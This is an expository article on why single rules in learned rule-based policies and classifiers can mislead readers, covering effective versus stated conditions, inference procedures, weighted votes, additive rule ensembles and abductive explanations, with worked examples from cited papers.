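# Interpreting learned rule-based policies whose rules depend on one another

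## Rule-based policies and how they are learned

A rule-based policy is a collection of IF-THEN rules that determines what an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, does in each situation it meets. Researchers usually let a learning algorithm find the rules, and they prefer rules to other kinds of model mainly because people can read them. Reading them one at a time can mislead, though, and a very small policy is enough to show how. Suppose a warehouse robot has two rules, checks them from the top and follows the first that applies:

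1. IF the battery is below 20%, THEN drive to the charger.
2. IF a parcel is within reach, THEN pick it up.

Someone who reads only the parcel rule will expect the robot to pick up any parcel it can reach. When the battery is at 10%, however, the robot drives to the charger even if a parcel is within reach. The parcel rule is correct, but it applies only when the battery rule one line above it does not.

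### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error. The *state* is what the agent observes at a given moment (here, the battery level and whether a parcel is near), the *action* is what it does next, and a *policy* is a mapping from states to actions. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, and it often gives later rewards less weight:

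G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a parcel worth one point adds a full point to the return if the robot delivers it at once and about 0.36 if delivery takes twenty steps. Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023), in *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, score a policy by its average return over a set of starting states. This score depends only on what the agent does, so two policies with quite different rules can have the same score.

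The IF part of a rule is its *antecedent* and the THEN part its *consequent*. A rule *matches* a state when the state satisfies the antecedent. Several rules may match at once, or none, so every rule-based policy needs an *inference procedure*, a fixed method for turning the matching rules into one action. The robot's rules form a *decision list*, in which the rules are ordered and the first match determines the action. In a *decision set* the rules have no order, so the policy needs a way to choose between matching rules that disagree, for example by giving each rule a learned strength. Many rule sets end with a *default rule*, which supplies the action when nothing else matches. The robot's might be "otherwise, continue along the route". Without a default rule there can be a *coverage gap*, a set of states that no rule matches. The systems that Bishop and colleagues built have no default,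 so a policy that reaches such a state during its test produces no action and scores zero.

### Why people want rules

The usual alternative is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that mean little to a reader. In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo (2019) argue for more readable policies because people can check whether they are safe and lawful, can debug them, and may learn something about the task from them. Rules can also carry over better to new situations. Jiang and Luo trained agents to unstack a column of four blocks and then tested them on seven. Their logic rules earned an average return of 0.868 out of a possible 0.880, while the comparison network never finished the task.

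Policies can also be made legible with little loss in performance. Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022), in *EVOTER*, evolved both rule sets and neural networks to recommend treatments for heart-failure patients. The best rule sets reached a predicted death rate of 10.8% and the best networks 10.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also point out that an expert can edit a rule, for instance to remove a bias, which is very hard to do with a network's weights.

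Shahrzad and colleagues go further and treat a policy made of readable rules as itself readable, writing that reviewing such rules explains a model's behaviour "comprehensively in an exact human-readable form". On the introductory web page *learning classifier systems*, a researcher in the field describes a "competing, yet collaborative population of individually interpretable" rules. The difficulty is that it is not obvious what interpreting a single rule reveals about a population whose rules compete and collaborate.

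Even a domain expert can misread a single rule. Shahrzad and colleagues print a rule set for prescribing diabetes drugs, together with an expert's version in plain English. One rule matches only if the indicator for "aged 80 to 90" is at least 2.29 times the indicator for "newborn admission", and both indicators are either 0 or 1. For a newborn admission the right-hand side is 2.29, so the rule cannot match. For everyone else it is 0, so the rule always matches. The expert described it as a rule for newborn admissions, when it applies to everyone except them. Clearer notation would probably have prevented this mistake, but it would not help with the warehouse robot, whose rules are already as plain as they can be.

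### Stated and effective conditions

What the robot's parcel rule calls for is a distinction between two sets of states. The *stated condition* of a rule is the set of states that satisfy its antecedent as written. The *effective condition* is the set of states in which the rule determines the action once the whole rule set is taken into account. For the parcel rule, with the default added at the bottom of the list, the two come apart in one row of the table:

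| Battery | Parcel within reach? | In the stated condition? | In the effective condition? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | yes | yes | yes | picks up the parcel |
| 20% or more | no | no | no | continues along the route |
| below 20% | yes | yes | **no** | drives to the charger |
| below 20% | no | no | no | drives to the charger |

Swapping the two rules changes the bold "no" to a "yes". The robot will then go on collecting parcels until its battery dies, even though the parcel rule itself has not changed. A rule's stated condition can be read from the rule alone, but its effective condition depends on the whole rule set, so an edit anywhere in the set can change it. The default rule is the extreme case because it has no antecedent. As written it covers every state, but in practice it applies only where no other rule does.

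The same thing happens in real evolved rule sets. One example from Shahrzad and colleagues, a classifier rather than a policy, predicts whether an intensive-care patient's blood pressure will be low, normal or high within the next half hour. It has sixteen rules and a default, and the first rule that matches determines the prediction. Rule 6 predicts "Normal" whenever the current mean pressure is below 97.53 mmHg, which on its own would include a patient at 60 mmHg. In the full list, rule 3 predicts "Low" for everyone below 72.75 mmHg, so that patient never reaches rule 6.

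Rule 10 is odder because it gives "High" whenever the standard deviation of the pressure is small, although a steady pressure is no sign of a high one. It makes sense only in light of rules 3 and 6, which together have already removed every patient below 97.53 mmHg, so that rule 10 applies only to people whose pressure is already high. Rules 7, 12 and 16 have empty effective conditions and can never decide a case, since each requires a pressure that rule 3 or rule 6 has already handled. Emergency physicians who evaluated the rules found them meaningful, which is easy to believe of the list as a whole but not of rule 10 by itself.

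### Two ways to evolve a rule set

Many rule sets like these come from a genetic algorithm, and few from a person who had the whole list in view. A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and makes new ones by recombining and randomly altering the better ones. The two dominant designs, named after the universities where they began, differ in what counts as one candidate.

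In a Michigan system each individual is a single rule, and the whole population is the policy. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) traces the idea to John Holland, who proposed it in 1976 and built the first working version with Judith Reitman two years later. In the form that Holland made standard in 1980, every rule that matches the current state bids for control. Rules with more credit and more specific conditions bid more, and a lottery weighted by the bids picks the winner. The winner's bid goes to the rules that acted one step earlier, so credit travels back along the chain of rules that led to a reward. From time to time the genetic algorithm replaces weak rules with new ones bred from those with the most credit.

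Holland hoped that specific rules would come to outbid general ones in the situations that mattered, building up layers of rules and exceptions. In such a system, a general rule may be wrong about the exceptional cases and still survive, because another rule usually outbids it there.

Later Michigan systems scored rules differently. In XCS, the best known of them, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995, a rule's fitness depends on how accurately it predicts the reward its action will bring. This removes rules that are right in some of the states they match and wrong in others, but XCS rules can mislead a reader in a different way. As Bishop and colleagues explain, XCS should ideally learn about every pairing of state and action, including bad actions. It can therefore keep a rule for correctly predicting that its action will bring a low reward. Read alone, such a rule looks like an instruction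 to take that action, but the policy will avoid it because it chooses the action with the highest predicted reward.

In a Pittsburgh system each individual is a whole rule set, and the rule sets compete with one another. Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990), in *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, searched the space of complete policies in this way with a simple flight simulator. Such a system generates a few hundred random rule sets, lets each one control the agent for a number of episodes, and uses the average return as its score. It then picks parents from among the better sets, exchanges material between them, makes a few random changes and repeats the process. This takes many episodes. On the largest and most unpredictable of their test grids, Bishop and colleagues needed about 2.3 million episodes per generation for one of their systems, and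 ran it for 250 generations.

Because each rule set gets a single score, selection favors rules for their effect within the set, which lets them adapt to one another. Suppose evolution has found the robot's two rules, with the charger rule on top, and a mutation then changes the parcel rule to "IF a parcel is within reach and the battery is at 20% or more". The new wording better describes what the rule does, but the robot behaves exactly as before and the return stays the same, so selection does not favor the change. Similarly, a parcel rule that would drain the battery if used alone does no harm below the charger rule, so it gets passed on.

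Default rules are a clear example of rules that depend on one another. Shahrzad and colleagues report that evolution often settles on the most common action as the default and then tunes the other rules as exceptions to it. Their evolved policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart has two rules. The first pushes the cart left when a certain relation holds between the cart's velocity and the pole's angle. The second is a default that pushes the cart right, but only when the first rule doesn't apply.

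Crossover keeps disrupting these arrangements. In one of the crossover methods that Shahrzad and colleagues use, the child takes its upper rules from one parent and its lower rules from the other. In a decision list, the lower rules keep their wording, but their effective conditions change because different rules now sit above them. Some combinations of rules fail. In *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023) found many rule sets with the worst possible score on a task where a car must escape from a valley. They note that this can happen because the rules "do not cooperate enough to reach the goal" or because they leave states uncovered.

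In *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) describe how scoring a rule set as a whole can make the model harder to explain. Several rules change at once in each generation, so an improvement to one may not show in the set's score, and the algorithm may discard it. A badly placed rule may also leave performance unharmed but mislead anyone who tries to explain the model from its rule conditions. Their method instead scores each rule separately, on its error and how much of the input space it covers, and then runs a second search to choose a small subset of the finished rules. On four regression datasets, it performed about as well as a version of XCS made for regression. The rules still depend on one another because the finished model blends the predictions of overlapping rules, but the method removes the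 pressure to fit one rule's condition around another rule's errors.

Michigan systems tend to produce far more rules than Pittsburgh systems. On an eight-by-eight grid of slippery ice, Bishop and colleagues counted only the rules behind the agent's preferred actions, and found an average of 272.2 for XCS and 18.4 for one of their Pittsburgh systems. They call the smaller sets more parsimonious "and therefore more interpretable". Eighteen rules are less to read than 272, but the count doesn't measure how many of the others a person has to keep in mind to know what any one rule does.

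### Other routes to a rule set

Some researchers train a neural network first and extract rules from it afterwards. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, evolve whole rule sets and score each by the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network, with an optional second objective that favours fewer conditions. They tested this on medical classification, not on control. Their rule sets again end in a default rule that gives the most common answer, and the other rules pick out exceptions. Jiang and Luo write down many candidate rules in first-order logic (logic with variables, so that one rule can cover any block), attach a weight to each, and, instead of evolving the rules, adjust the weights in small steps that raise the expected return. Their rules compete with one another, and they also depend on one another by definition, because the algorithm creates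 intermediate concepts and uses them inside other rules. In their block-stacking policy, the rule for moving block X onto Y has two conditions, "pred3(Y)" and "pred4(X,Y)", and to understand either one, a reader has to look up the rules that define it.

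## How the inference procedure changes what a rule means

Shahrzad and colleagues print all their evolved rule sets in one format, as numbered IF-THEN rules with a default at the bottom, but run them in different ways. In the blood-pressure list and the lists for two control tasks, the first rule that matches determines the output. In the lists that recommend medical treatments, every matching rule proposes an action, and the program picks one by comparing numerical coefficients. The rule numbers therefore give the order of priority in the blood-pressure list but are only labels in the diabetes list, and a reader cannot tell from the format which way a list is run.

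The antecedents and the inference procedure together determine a rule's effective condition. In the formulas below, Aᵢ is the stated condition of rule i, Eᵢ is its effective condition, "∧" means "and", and "¬" means "not".

### First match

In a decision list, a rule determines the output where its own antecedent holds and no earlier one does:

Eᵢ = Aᵢ ∧ ¬A₁ ∧ ¬A₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Aᵢ₋₁

The definition behind this formula comes from Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*. One of his examples has five yes-or-no variables and four items:

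1. IF x₁ and not x₃, THEN 0.
2. IF not x₁ and x₂ and x₅, THEN 1.
3. IF not x₃ and not x₄, THEN 1.
4. Otherwise 0.

Eight of the 32 possible inputs satisfy the antecedent of item 3. Item 1 has already given four of them the opposite answer, and item 2 has given another a 1, the same answer item 3 would give. Item 3 therefore decides only the remaining three, and someone who reads it alone will be wrong about half the inputs it describes.

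Rivest described a decision list as a general pattern with exceptions, which come first. The rules can be short partly because their order supplies some of their conditions. In the list "IF x₁ THEN 0; IF x₂ THEN 1; IF x₃ THEN 1; otherwise 0", no rule has more than one condition. The second and third rules apply only when x₁ is false, because the first rule handles every other case. Rules that give the same 1s in any order must state that condition, so they need two conditions each: "not x₁ and x₂", and "not x₁ and x₃". Rivest's general theorem is that, for a given limit on the number of conditions per rule, decision lists can express every function that the standard unordered formulas can, and some that those formulas cannot. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a false claim in his proof and proved a stronger theorem from which his result still follows.

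Rules in an ordered list are hard for experts to check because each rule depends on the ones before it. Clark and Boswell (1991), in *Rule Induction with CN2*, give the example "IF it has feathers THEN bird, ELSE IF it has two legs THEN human". The second rule is false by itself, since birds also have two legs. They point out that the problem gets worse further down a long list, and that experts usually have to validate rules before anyone uses them. The observation slightly predates their paper. Segal and Etzioni (1994), in *Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules*, credit it to Clark and Niblett, who published the original CN2 algorithm in 1989.

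Segal and Etzioni also show how misleading the accuracy of a single rule can be. Suppose two rules each match 50 cases out of 100 and are right about 40 of them. If they share no cases, the list answers all 100 and gets 80 right. If they share 40 cases, the list answers only 60, and the lower rule determines just ten of those answers. Although the lower rule is 80% accurate on all the cases it matches, it could be wrong on all ten, and the list would then get only 40 of its 60 answers right, or 67%.

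One remedy is to build decision lists only from *homogeneous* rules, whose accuracy stays the same no matter what conditions are added to the antecedent. Every decision list has an equivalent made of such rules, but the proof constructs it by splitting each rule that isn't homogeneous in two, repeatedly if necessary, so the new list may be much longer. Readers also still have to check the rules above a homogeneous rule to find out when it applies.

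The same thing happens with very simple antecedents. In *Directional Decision Lists*, Goessling and Kang (2015) learned a list that picks out the passengers who died on the *Titanic*. Its first three conditions are "male adult", "passenger in third class" and "adult in second class". The third applies only to women, although it doesn't mention sex, because the first has already taken all the men. It doesn't imply that most of these women died, because the method requires only that death was more likely among the people a rule selects than among those still left over.

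The order of the rules makes no difference to the answer when every rule except the default has the same consequent, as Goessling and Kang note. Their example is a classifier that determines whether X has won a finished game of tic-tac-toe. Eight rules are enough, one for each line of three Xs, with "X did not win" as the default. A reader can interpret each of these eight rules on its own, in any order.

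### The blood-pressure list, step by step

The blood-pressure list has no such uniformity. It is a predictor, not a controller, and its three outputs are Low (an average pressure of 55 mmHg or less), Normal (above 55 and up to 85) and High (above 85). Besides the mean and standard deviation of recent readings, it uses their skew, which measures how lopsided they are, and their kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outliers are. These are the first six rules:

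| Rule | Antecedent (pressures in mmHg) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean 4 minutes ago below 72.75, and kurtosis 3 minutes ago below 4.09 | Low |
| 2 | skew 10 minutes ago above 2.01, mean 8 minutes ago below 88.92, and skew 4 minutes ago below 0.15 | Normal |
| 3 | mean now below 72.75 | Low |
| 4 | mean 10 minutes ago below 73.10 | Low |
| 5 | mean 1 minute ago between 73.10 and 121.96, and mean 4 minutes ago above 88.92 | High |
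| 6 | mean now below 97.53 | Normal |

Rule 3 keeps the lowest pressures away from rule 6, but the formula brings in the other four antecedents as well. Rule 6 applies only to patients who fail all five:

- Failing rule 3 means that the current mean is at least 72.75, so rule 6 covers the range from 72.75 to 97.53.
- Failing rule 4 means that the mean ten minutes ago was at least 73.10.
- Failing rule 5 means that the mean four minutes ago was at most 88.92, unless the reading one minute ago was outside the range from 73.10 to 121.96.
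- Failing rules 1 and 2 excludes some patients with a recent dip or unusually lopsided readings.

For a patient whose mean pressure has held steady for ten minutes, the list predicts Low below 73.10 mmHg, Normal between 73.10 and 88.92, and High between 88.92 and 121.96. Rule 6 therefore makes sense as a rule for the middle range. Rule 2 is the exception. Because it comes before rule 3, the list predicts Normal even for a patient at 60 mmHg if the skew meets rule 2's condition.

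These bands also show that the list errs toward predicting Low. A patient who stays at 65 mmHg is Normal by the official definition, but the list will usually predict Low. This fits the true positive rate of 96% and false positive rate of 39.4% that Shahrzad and colleagues report on test data.

Rules 7, 12 and 16 can never determine a prediction, so deleting them would change nothing. Because each gives the same answer as the earlier rule that makes it redundant, they mislead a reader much less than rule 6 does.

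These rules probably survived evolution because the algorithm screens out inactive rules by counting how often each rule's antecedent is true. This count measures only the stated condition, so Rule 7 can have a high count without ever determining a prediction.

The wording of rules further down the list is an even less reliable guide to which patients they cover. Rule 8 predicts Low if the mean was below 72.75 four minutes ago and an earlier kurtosis was high. Only patients with a current mean of at least 97.53 reach this rule, so it applies only to those whose pressure has risen by more than 24 mmHg in four minutes, though read alone it seems to be an ordinary rule about low pressure. Rule 13 requires, among other things, a current kurtosis below 4.09, but this condition has no effect because rule 11 has already covered every remaining patient with a kurtosis above 1.00.

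### What is left for the default rule

A default rule applies where every other antecedent fails:

E_default = ¬A₁ ∧ ¬A₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Aₙ

The number of states left for a default rule depends on how much the other rules overlap, as well as on how many states each of them matches. In an example from Segal and Etzioni, two rules each match 50 of 100 cases. They leave no cases for the default if they share none, and 40 if they share 40.

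The default in the blood-pressure list predicts Normal, but it appears that it can never apply. To reach it, a patient must fail both rule 11, which means a current kurtosis of at most 1.00, and rule 15, which means a current skew of at least 1.95. For any set of readings, the kurtosis is at least one more than the square of the skew, so a skew of 1.95 or more requires a kurtosis of at least 4.80. Some software subtracts 3 from the kurtosis so that a bell curve scores zero, but the minimum is then 1.80, which is still above 1.00. If both features come from the same readings, as the notation suggests, no patient can reach the default. A reader could compare every antecedent with every other and miss this, because the conflict follows from what the features measure.

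### Highest strength

In an unordered set, one way to settle disagreements is to give each rule a strength and follow the strongest rule that matches. The effective condition is then

Eᵢ = the states in Aᵢ where strengthᵢ(s) > strengthⱼ(s) for every other matching rule j

Rivals with the same consequent do not affect the action, so only rivals that propose a different action matter for predicting behaviour. In PPL-ST, one of the two Pittsburgh systems that Bishop and colleagues built, a rule's strength is its predicted payoff minus the standard deviation of that payoff, which favours rules with consistent payoffs. Because the predicted payoff is a linear function of the state, a rule can be stronger than its rival in some of the states they both match and weaker in others.

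Suppose the warehouse robot uses this method, and write b for the battery level in percent. The charger rule, which matches when b is below 20, has a predicted payoff of 0.6 and a variance of 0.01, so its strength is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The parcel rule has a predicted payoff of 0.5 + 0.02b and a variance of 0.04, so its strength is 0.3 + 0.02b. The parcel rule is stronger when b is above 10, a threshold that appears in neither rule's antecedent. With a parcel in reach, the robot will therefore pick it up at 15% battery but drive to the charger at 5%. At 8%, the parcel rule has the higher predicted payoff, 0.66 against 0.6, but the robot still drives to the charger because the parcel rule's payoff is less certain.

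A rule's strength also depends on the other rules. PPL-ST estimates strengths by letting the whole rule set control the agent and recording what follows, so a rule gets a high payoff only if the rules that act after it also work well. In the flight-simulator system by Grefenstette and colleagues, the connection between a rule and its strength was even weaker, because the system credited every rule active during an episode with the same payoff, whether it acted at the start or the end. Bishop and colleagues point out that such a system cannot distinguish an early rule that contributed little to the reward from a late one that produced most of it.

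In Holland's older design, a lottery weighted by the bids picks which rule acts, so a rule has no fixed set of states in which it decides the action. If two rules bid 3 and 1 in the same state, the first acts about three times out of four.

For each action, XCS averages the payoffs that the matching rules predict, giving more weight to rules with higher fitness, and it chooses the action with the highest average. If two equally fit rules predict 0.8 and 0.2 for turning left, and a single rule predicts 0.6 for turning right, XCS turns right. The highest prediction is for turning left, but the other rule for that action lowers its average to 0.5. Adding a third rule that predicts 0.5 for turning left would not change that average, whereas in a vote it would add support for turning left.

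### Votes

In a weighted vote, each action gets the total weight of the matching rules that propose it, and the highest total wins:

V(s, a) = the sum of wᵢ over all rules i that match s and propose a

Clark and Boswell turned to voting because they wanted rules that people could read individually. The ordered version of CN2 removes all the examples that a new rule covers before it looks for the next one, so each later rule has to be good only on what remains. Their unordered version works through one class at a time and removes only the examples of that class. The examples of other classes stay in, and every rule has to hold up against all of them. When rules disagree about a new case, the program adds up how many training examples of each class the matching rules covered. The paper illustrates this with three rules:

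| Rule | Birds covered | Elephants covered |
|---|---|---|
| IF two legs and feathers, THEN bird | 13 | 0 |
| IF large and does not fly, THEN elephant | 2 | 10 |
| IF it has a beak, THEN bird | 20 | 0 |

Something large, feathered, beaked and two-legged that cannot fly matches all three rules. The totals are 35 for bird and 10 for elephant, so the answer is bird. No single rule is responsible for it, since the answer would still be bird without the first rule (22 to 10) or without the third (15 to 10).

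The elephant rule determines the classifier's answer only for large flightless things that have no beak and are not both two-legged and feathered. Its antecedent doesn't mention beaks, legs or feathers, so even with the order of the rules removed, we can't tell from this rule alone when it determines the answer. Removing the order did give the rule a meaning of its own as evidence, separate from what the classifier will answer: ten of the twelve large flightless things in the training data were elephants.

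The unordered rules were also slightly more accurate, by 2 percentage points on average over twelve datasets. Clark and Boswell suggest that sharing a decision among several rules reduces the effect of noise and of an occasional bad rule. One dataset came from a control task and contained 1,044 examples of how a person balanced a pole on a cart. The unordered rules predicted the person's action 72.0% of the time and the ordered ones 70.6%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. However, the unordered sets were about twice the size of the ordered lists.

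When rules vote, the effective condition needs a slightly different definition. A natural choice is to call a rule *pivotal* in a state if removing it would change the action. A rule that supports the winning action is pivotal only if its weight is larger than the winning margin. Suppose the robot's charger rule has a weight of 0.6, and two rules for picking up the parcel, one about reach and one about a clear aisle, have weights of 0.35 each. When all three match, picking up the parcel wins by 0.70 to 0.60, although the charger rule has the largest weight. Both parcel rules are pivotal because each weighs more than the margin of 0.10.

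With a third parcel rule, also weighted 0.35, the totals become 1.05 and 0.60, and none of the parcel rules is pivotal any more. Deleting any two sends the robot to the charger, but someone who deleted them one at a time would conclude that all three were useless. An explanation of such a decision has to involve several rules or describe the state directly. An abductive explanation does the latter by giving a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the outcome. Fuzzy systems add a further complication because their rules can match partially.

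### Rules that add to a value

A recent method for reinforcement learning takes the sum a step further and lets each rule add to the estimated value of an action. It comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*. Each action a has its own rules, each with a positive or negative weight β, and the value of the action in state s is

Q(s, a) = β₁φ₁(s) + β₂φ₂(s) + … + βₖφₖ(s)

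Here φᵢ(s) is 1 if rule i matches and 0 if it doesn't. The value estimates the return from taking the action now and acting well afterwards, and the policy takes the action with the highest value.

During training, the agent stores its experience and calculates a target for each stored step, which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It then fits the rules for each action to the targets from the steps in which it took that action. The fitting procedure, from *Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2024), adds one rule at a time. It looks for the rule that best captures the remaining error in a way the existing rules cannot, then recalculates every weight. In later updates, the algorithm repeatedly removes the rule with the smallest weight, searches for a replacement and recalculates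 the weights until the error stops falling.

With ten rules per action, the method did about as well as a full lookup table and a DQN (a neural network that estimates the same values) on most of seven small tasks. The scores are averages over ten runs, and higher is better:

| Task | Rule ensemble | Lookup table | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −147.65 | −148.99 | −147.51 |
| Cliff Walk | −13.00 | −13.00 | −13.00 |
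| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| Taxi | −21.49 | 10.60 | 3.27 |
| Postman, 4×4 grid | 34.25 | 34.83 | 22.95 |
| Postman, 5×5 grid | 32.51 | 35.75 | 33.84 |
| Postman, 7×7 grid | 28.60 | 28.23 | 27.26 |

The paper says that the rules outperformed the benchmarks on several tasks, but this overstates the results against these two methods, most of which are ties or small differences. The rules clearly lose on Taxi, which the paper attributes to the fixed number of rules. More rules do not always help, though. On Mountain Car, ten rules per action gave the best reward of the sizes tested, while fifty gave the best success rate. *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a rule ensemble for choosing actions but uses a neural network to estimate values during training.

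The weights are the basis for calling the policy interpretable, but they are also the main difficulty in interpreting it. Because the algorithm recalculates all the weights together, each one describes what a rule adds *given the other rules*. Suppose an action is worth 10 in one state and 4 in another. Rule A matches both states and rule B matches only the second. The weights that fit exactly are 10 for A and −6 for B. On its own, B's negative weight suggests that the action is bad, although the action is worth 4 in the only state that B matches. Refitting without A changes B's weight to +4.

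The 2025 paper nevertheless explains its learned rules one at a time. In blackjack, one rule for hands with an ace that can still count as 11 adds −0.538 to the value of sticking when the dealer shows a nine or higher and the player has 20 or less. The paper concludes from this that hitting may be the better choice with 20 against a nine. But a player with 20 also matches a rule that adds +0.349 to sticking, and the two add up to −0.189. The policy has six more rules for sticking with such a hand, and one of them has a weight of +0.342, enough to make the total positive wherever the rule matches. Neither of the two rules for hitting matches here, so hitting has a value of exactly zero, and the choice depends on the sign of a sum of up to eight weights.

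In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It loses a point at every step, so no action can have a positive return. Yet one rule adds +3.124 to pushing left in part of the valley. This number makes sense only as a correction to the negative weights of other rules, not as a forecast of the return.

Another rule subtracts 8.35 from the value of pushing left when the velocity is between −0.006 and 0.009, and the paper describes it as a strong discouragement. For most of that range, a different rule subtracts 5.777 from the value of coasting. Together, these two rules leave pushing left only about 2.6 below coasting, a difference the remaining rules could easily reverse.

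One of the Mountain Car rules can still be interpreted on its own. It adds −28.2 to the total for pushing right whenever the car is stationary or moving left. Even if every rule in favour of pushing right matched, that total would be at most −20.1. The total for pushing left would be at least −18.4, even if every rule against it matched. The policy therefore never pushes right in those states, and a reader can establish this by adding up the weights of the other rules without looking at their antecedents.

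## What has been proved about explaining a decision from a rule set

The argument about the last Mountain Car rule is a small proof, because it holds for any position of the car. Researchers in logic-based explanation look for the same kind of guarantee for single decisions by asking which facts about a state were enough to determine the output.

### Facts that guarantee an output

Suppose a model κ gives the output c in a state v, whose features have the values v₁, v₂ and so on. A set X of features is a *weak abductive explanation* of that output if

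for every state x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

A set of features X is a weak abductive explanation if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. An *abductive explanation* is a weak abductive explanation from which no feature can be dropped without losing this guarantee. A different abductive explanation of the same decision may still have fewer features.

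Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give a three-rule list that makes a good first case. It has five features, each with the value 0, 1 or 2:

1. IF x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, THEN no.
2. IF x₃ ≠ 1, THEN yes.
3. Otherwise no.

In the state (0, 1, 0, 1, 1), rule 2 fires, meaning that it is the first rule to match, and the output is yes. Its antecedent mentions only x₃, but x₃ = 0 does not guarantee a yes, because changing x₁ to 1 makes rule 1 fire. To find an abductive explanation, start with all five values and try to free each feature in turn:

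- With x₁ free, it could be 1, and the output would be no. Keep x₁ = 0.
- With x₂ free, rule 1 still cannot match, because x₁ is 0. Drop x₂.
- With x₃ free, it could be 1, and the default would give no. Keep x₃ = 0.
- No rule mentions x₄ or x₅. Drop both.

The explanation is x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0. One condition comes from the rule that fired and the other from the rule above it.

In the state (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), rule 1 fires and the output is no. The rule's antecedent, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, is an abductive explanation. But x₃ = 1 alone is also one, because it stops rule 2 from matching and everything else in the list gives no. A reader who looked only at rule 1 would miss this second explanation, since x₃ does not appear in that rule.

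A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that could change the output if they took other values. For (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) there are two, {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive explanation could change the output while leaving in place all the values that guarantee it. Programs use this relation to compute each kind of explanation from the other.

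### When the rule that fired is explanation enough

Some researchers prefer decision sets because a single rule seems to explain each prediction. In *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) write that each rule "may be understood independently". They also point out that rules can overlap, and that explaining a default prediction requires the negation of every rule.

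*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) works out when the simple view is right. Its tests all check whether a logical formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that some state makes it true. Below, Aᵢ is the antecedent of rule i, and B is background knowledge about which states are possible, such as "nobody over 90 kg weighs less than 85 kg".

| Question | Test |
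|---|---|
| Can rules i and j match the same state? | Yes, if B ∧ Aᵢ ∧ Aⱼ is satisfiable |
| Can the default rule fire? | Yes, if B ∧ ¬A₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Aₙ is satisfiable |
| Is rule i redundant? | Yes, if no possible state matches it without also matching another rule with the same consequent |
| Is a condition in rule i locally redundant? | Yes, if B and the rule's other conditions already imply it |
| Is a condition in rule i globally redundant? | Yes, if every extra state that the rule would match without it already matches another rule with the same consequent |

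If two overlapping rules have different consequents, the overlap is negative. The answers depend on B. In the blood-pressure list, for example, B must include the mathematical relation between skew and kurtosis for the test to show that the default can never fire.

Siala and colleagues illustrate the tests with four rules:

| Rule | Antecedent | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | salary above 0, size not 140, age above 10, colour blue, weight above 80 | 1 |
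| 2 | salary above 0, size 140 | 1 |
| 3 | salary above 0, weight above 90 | 1 |
| 4 | size above 120, weight below 85 | 0 |

According to the background knowledge, people have a salary if and only if they are at least 18. This makes "age above 10" locally redundant in rule 1. "Size not 140" is globally redundant, because removing it would extend rule 1 only to cases of size 140 with a salary, which rule 2 already classifies as 1. Rule 1 can therefore shrink to three conditions: a salary, the colour blue and a weight above 80.

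Rules 1 and 4 overlap negatively, for instance at weight 82 and size 130, and so do rules 2 and 4 at weight 82 and size 140. Rules 3 and 4 cannot overlap, since no weight is both above 90 and below 85. Siala and colleagues also mistakenly describe rule 3 as redundant. A red case with a salary, size 130 and weight 95 matches only rule 3. Rule 3 would be redundant if rule 1 had no colour condition.

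The main result has two parts. First, if a rule matches a state and has no negative overlap with any other rule, its antecedent is a weak abductive explanation, because any state with the same values also matches the rule, and no rule with a different consequent can match there. In the example, only rule 3 has this property. Second, if the whole set also has no negative overlap and the rule has no redundant condition, the antecedent is a full abductive explanation, meaning that none of its conditions can be removed.

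The minimality part needs one more assumption, which this robot shows:

1. IF the battery is at 20% or more and the aisle is clear, THEN continue along the route.
2. IF the battery is below 20%, THEN drive to the charger.
3. Otherwise continue along the route.

The rules never conflict, and by the tests above neither condition in rule 1 is redundant. Yet a battery at 20% or more alone guarantees that the robot continues, because the default gives the same action when the aisle is blocked. The proof does not account for such cases. It works if the default has a different consequent from the rule in question, or can never fire.

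When rules vote, deleting a rule that is redundant under these tests can also change the action. The tests preserve the set of states that the rules for each action match, but those sets determine the action only when there is no negative overlap. If two parcel rules match exactly the same states and outvote the charger rule only together, either one is redundant under the test, but deleting it sends the robot to the charger.

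### What rule-learning software produces

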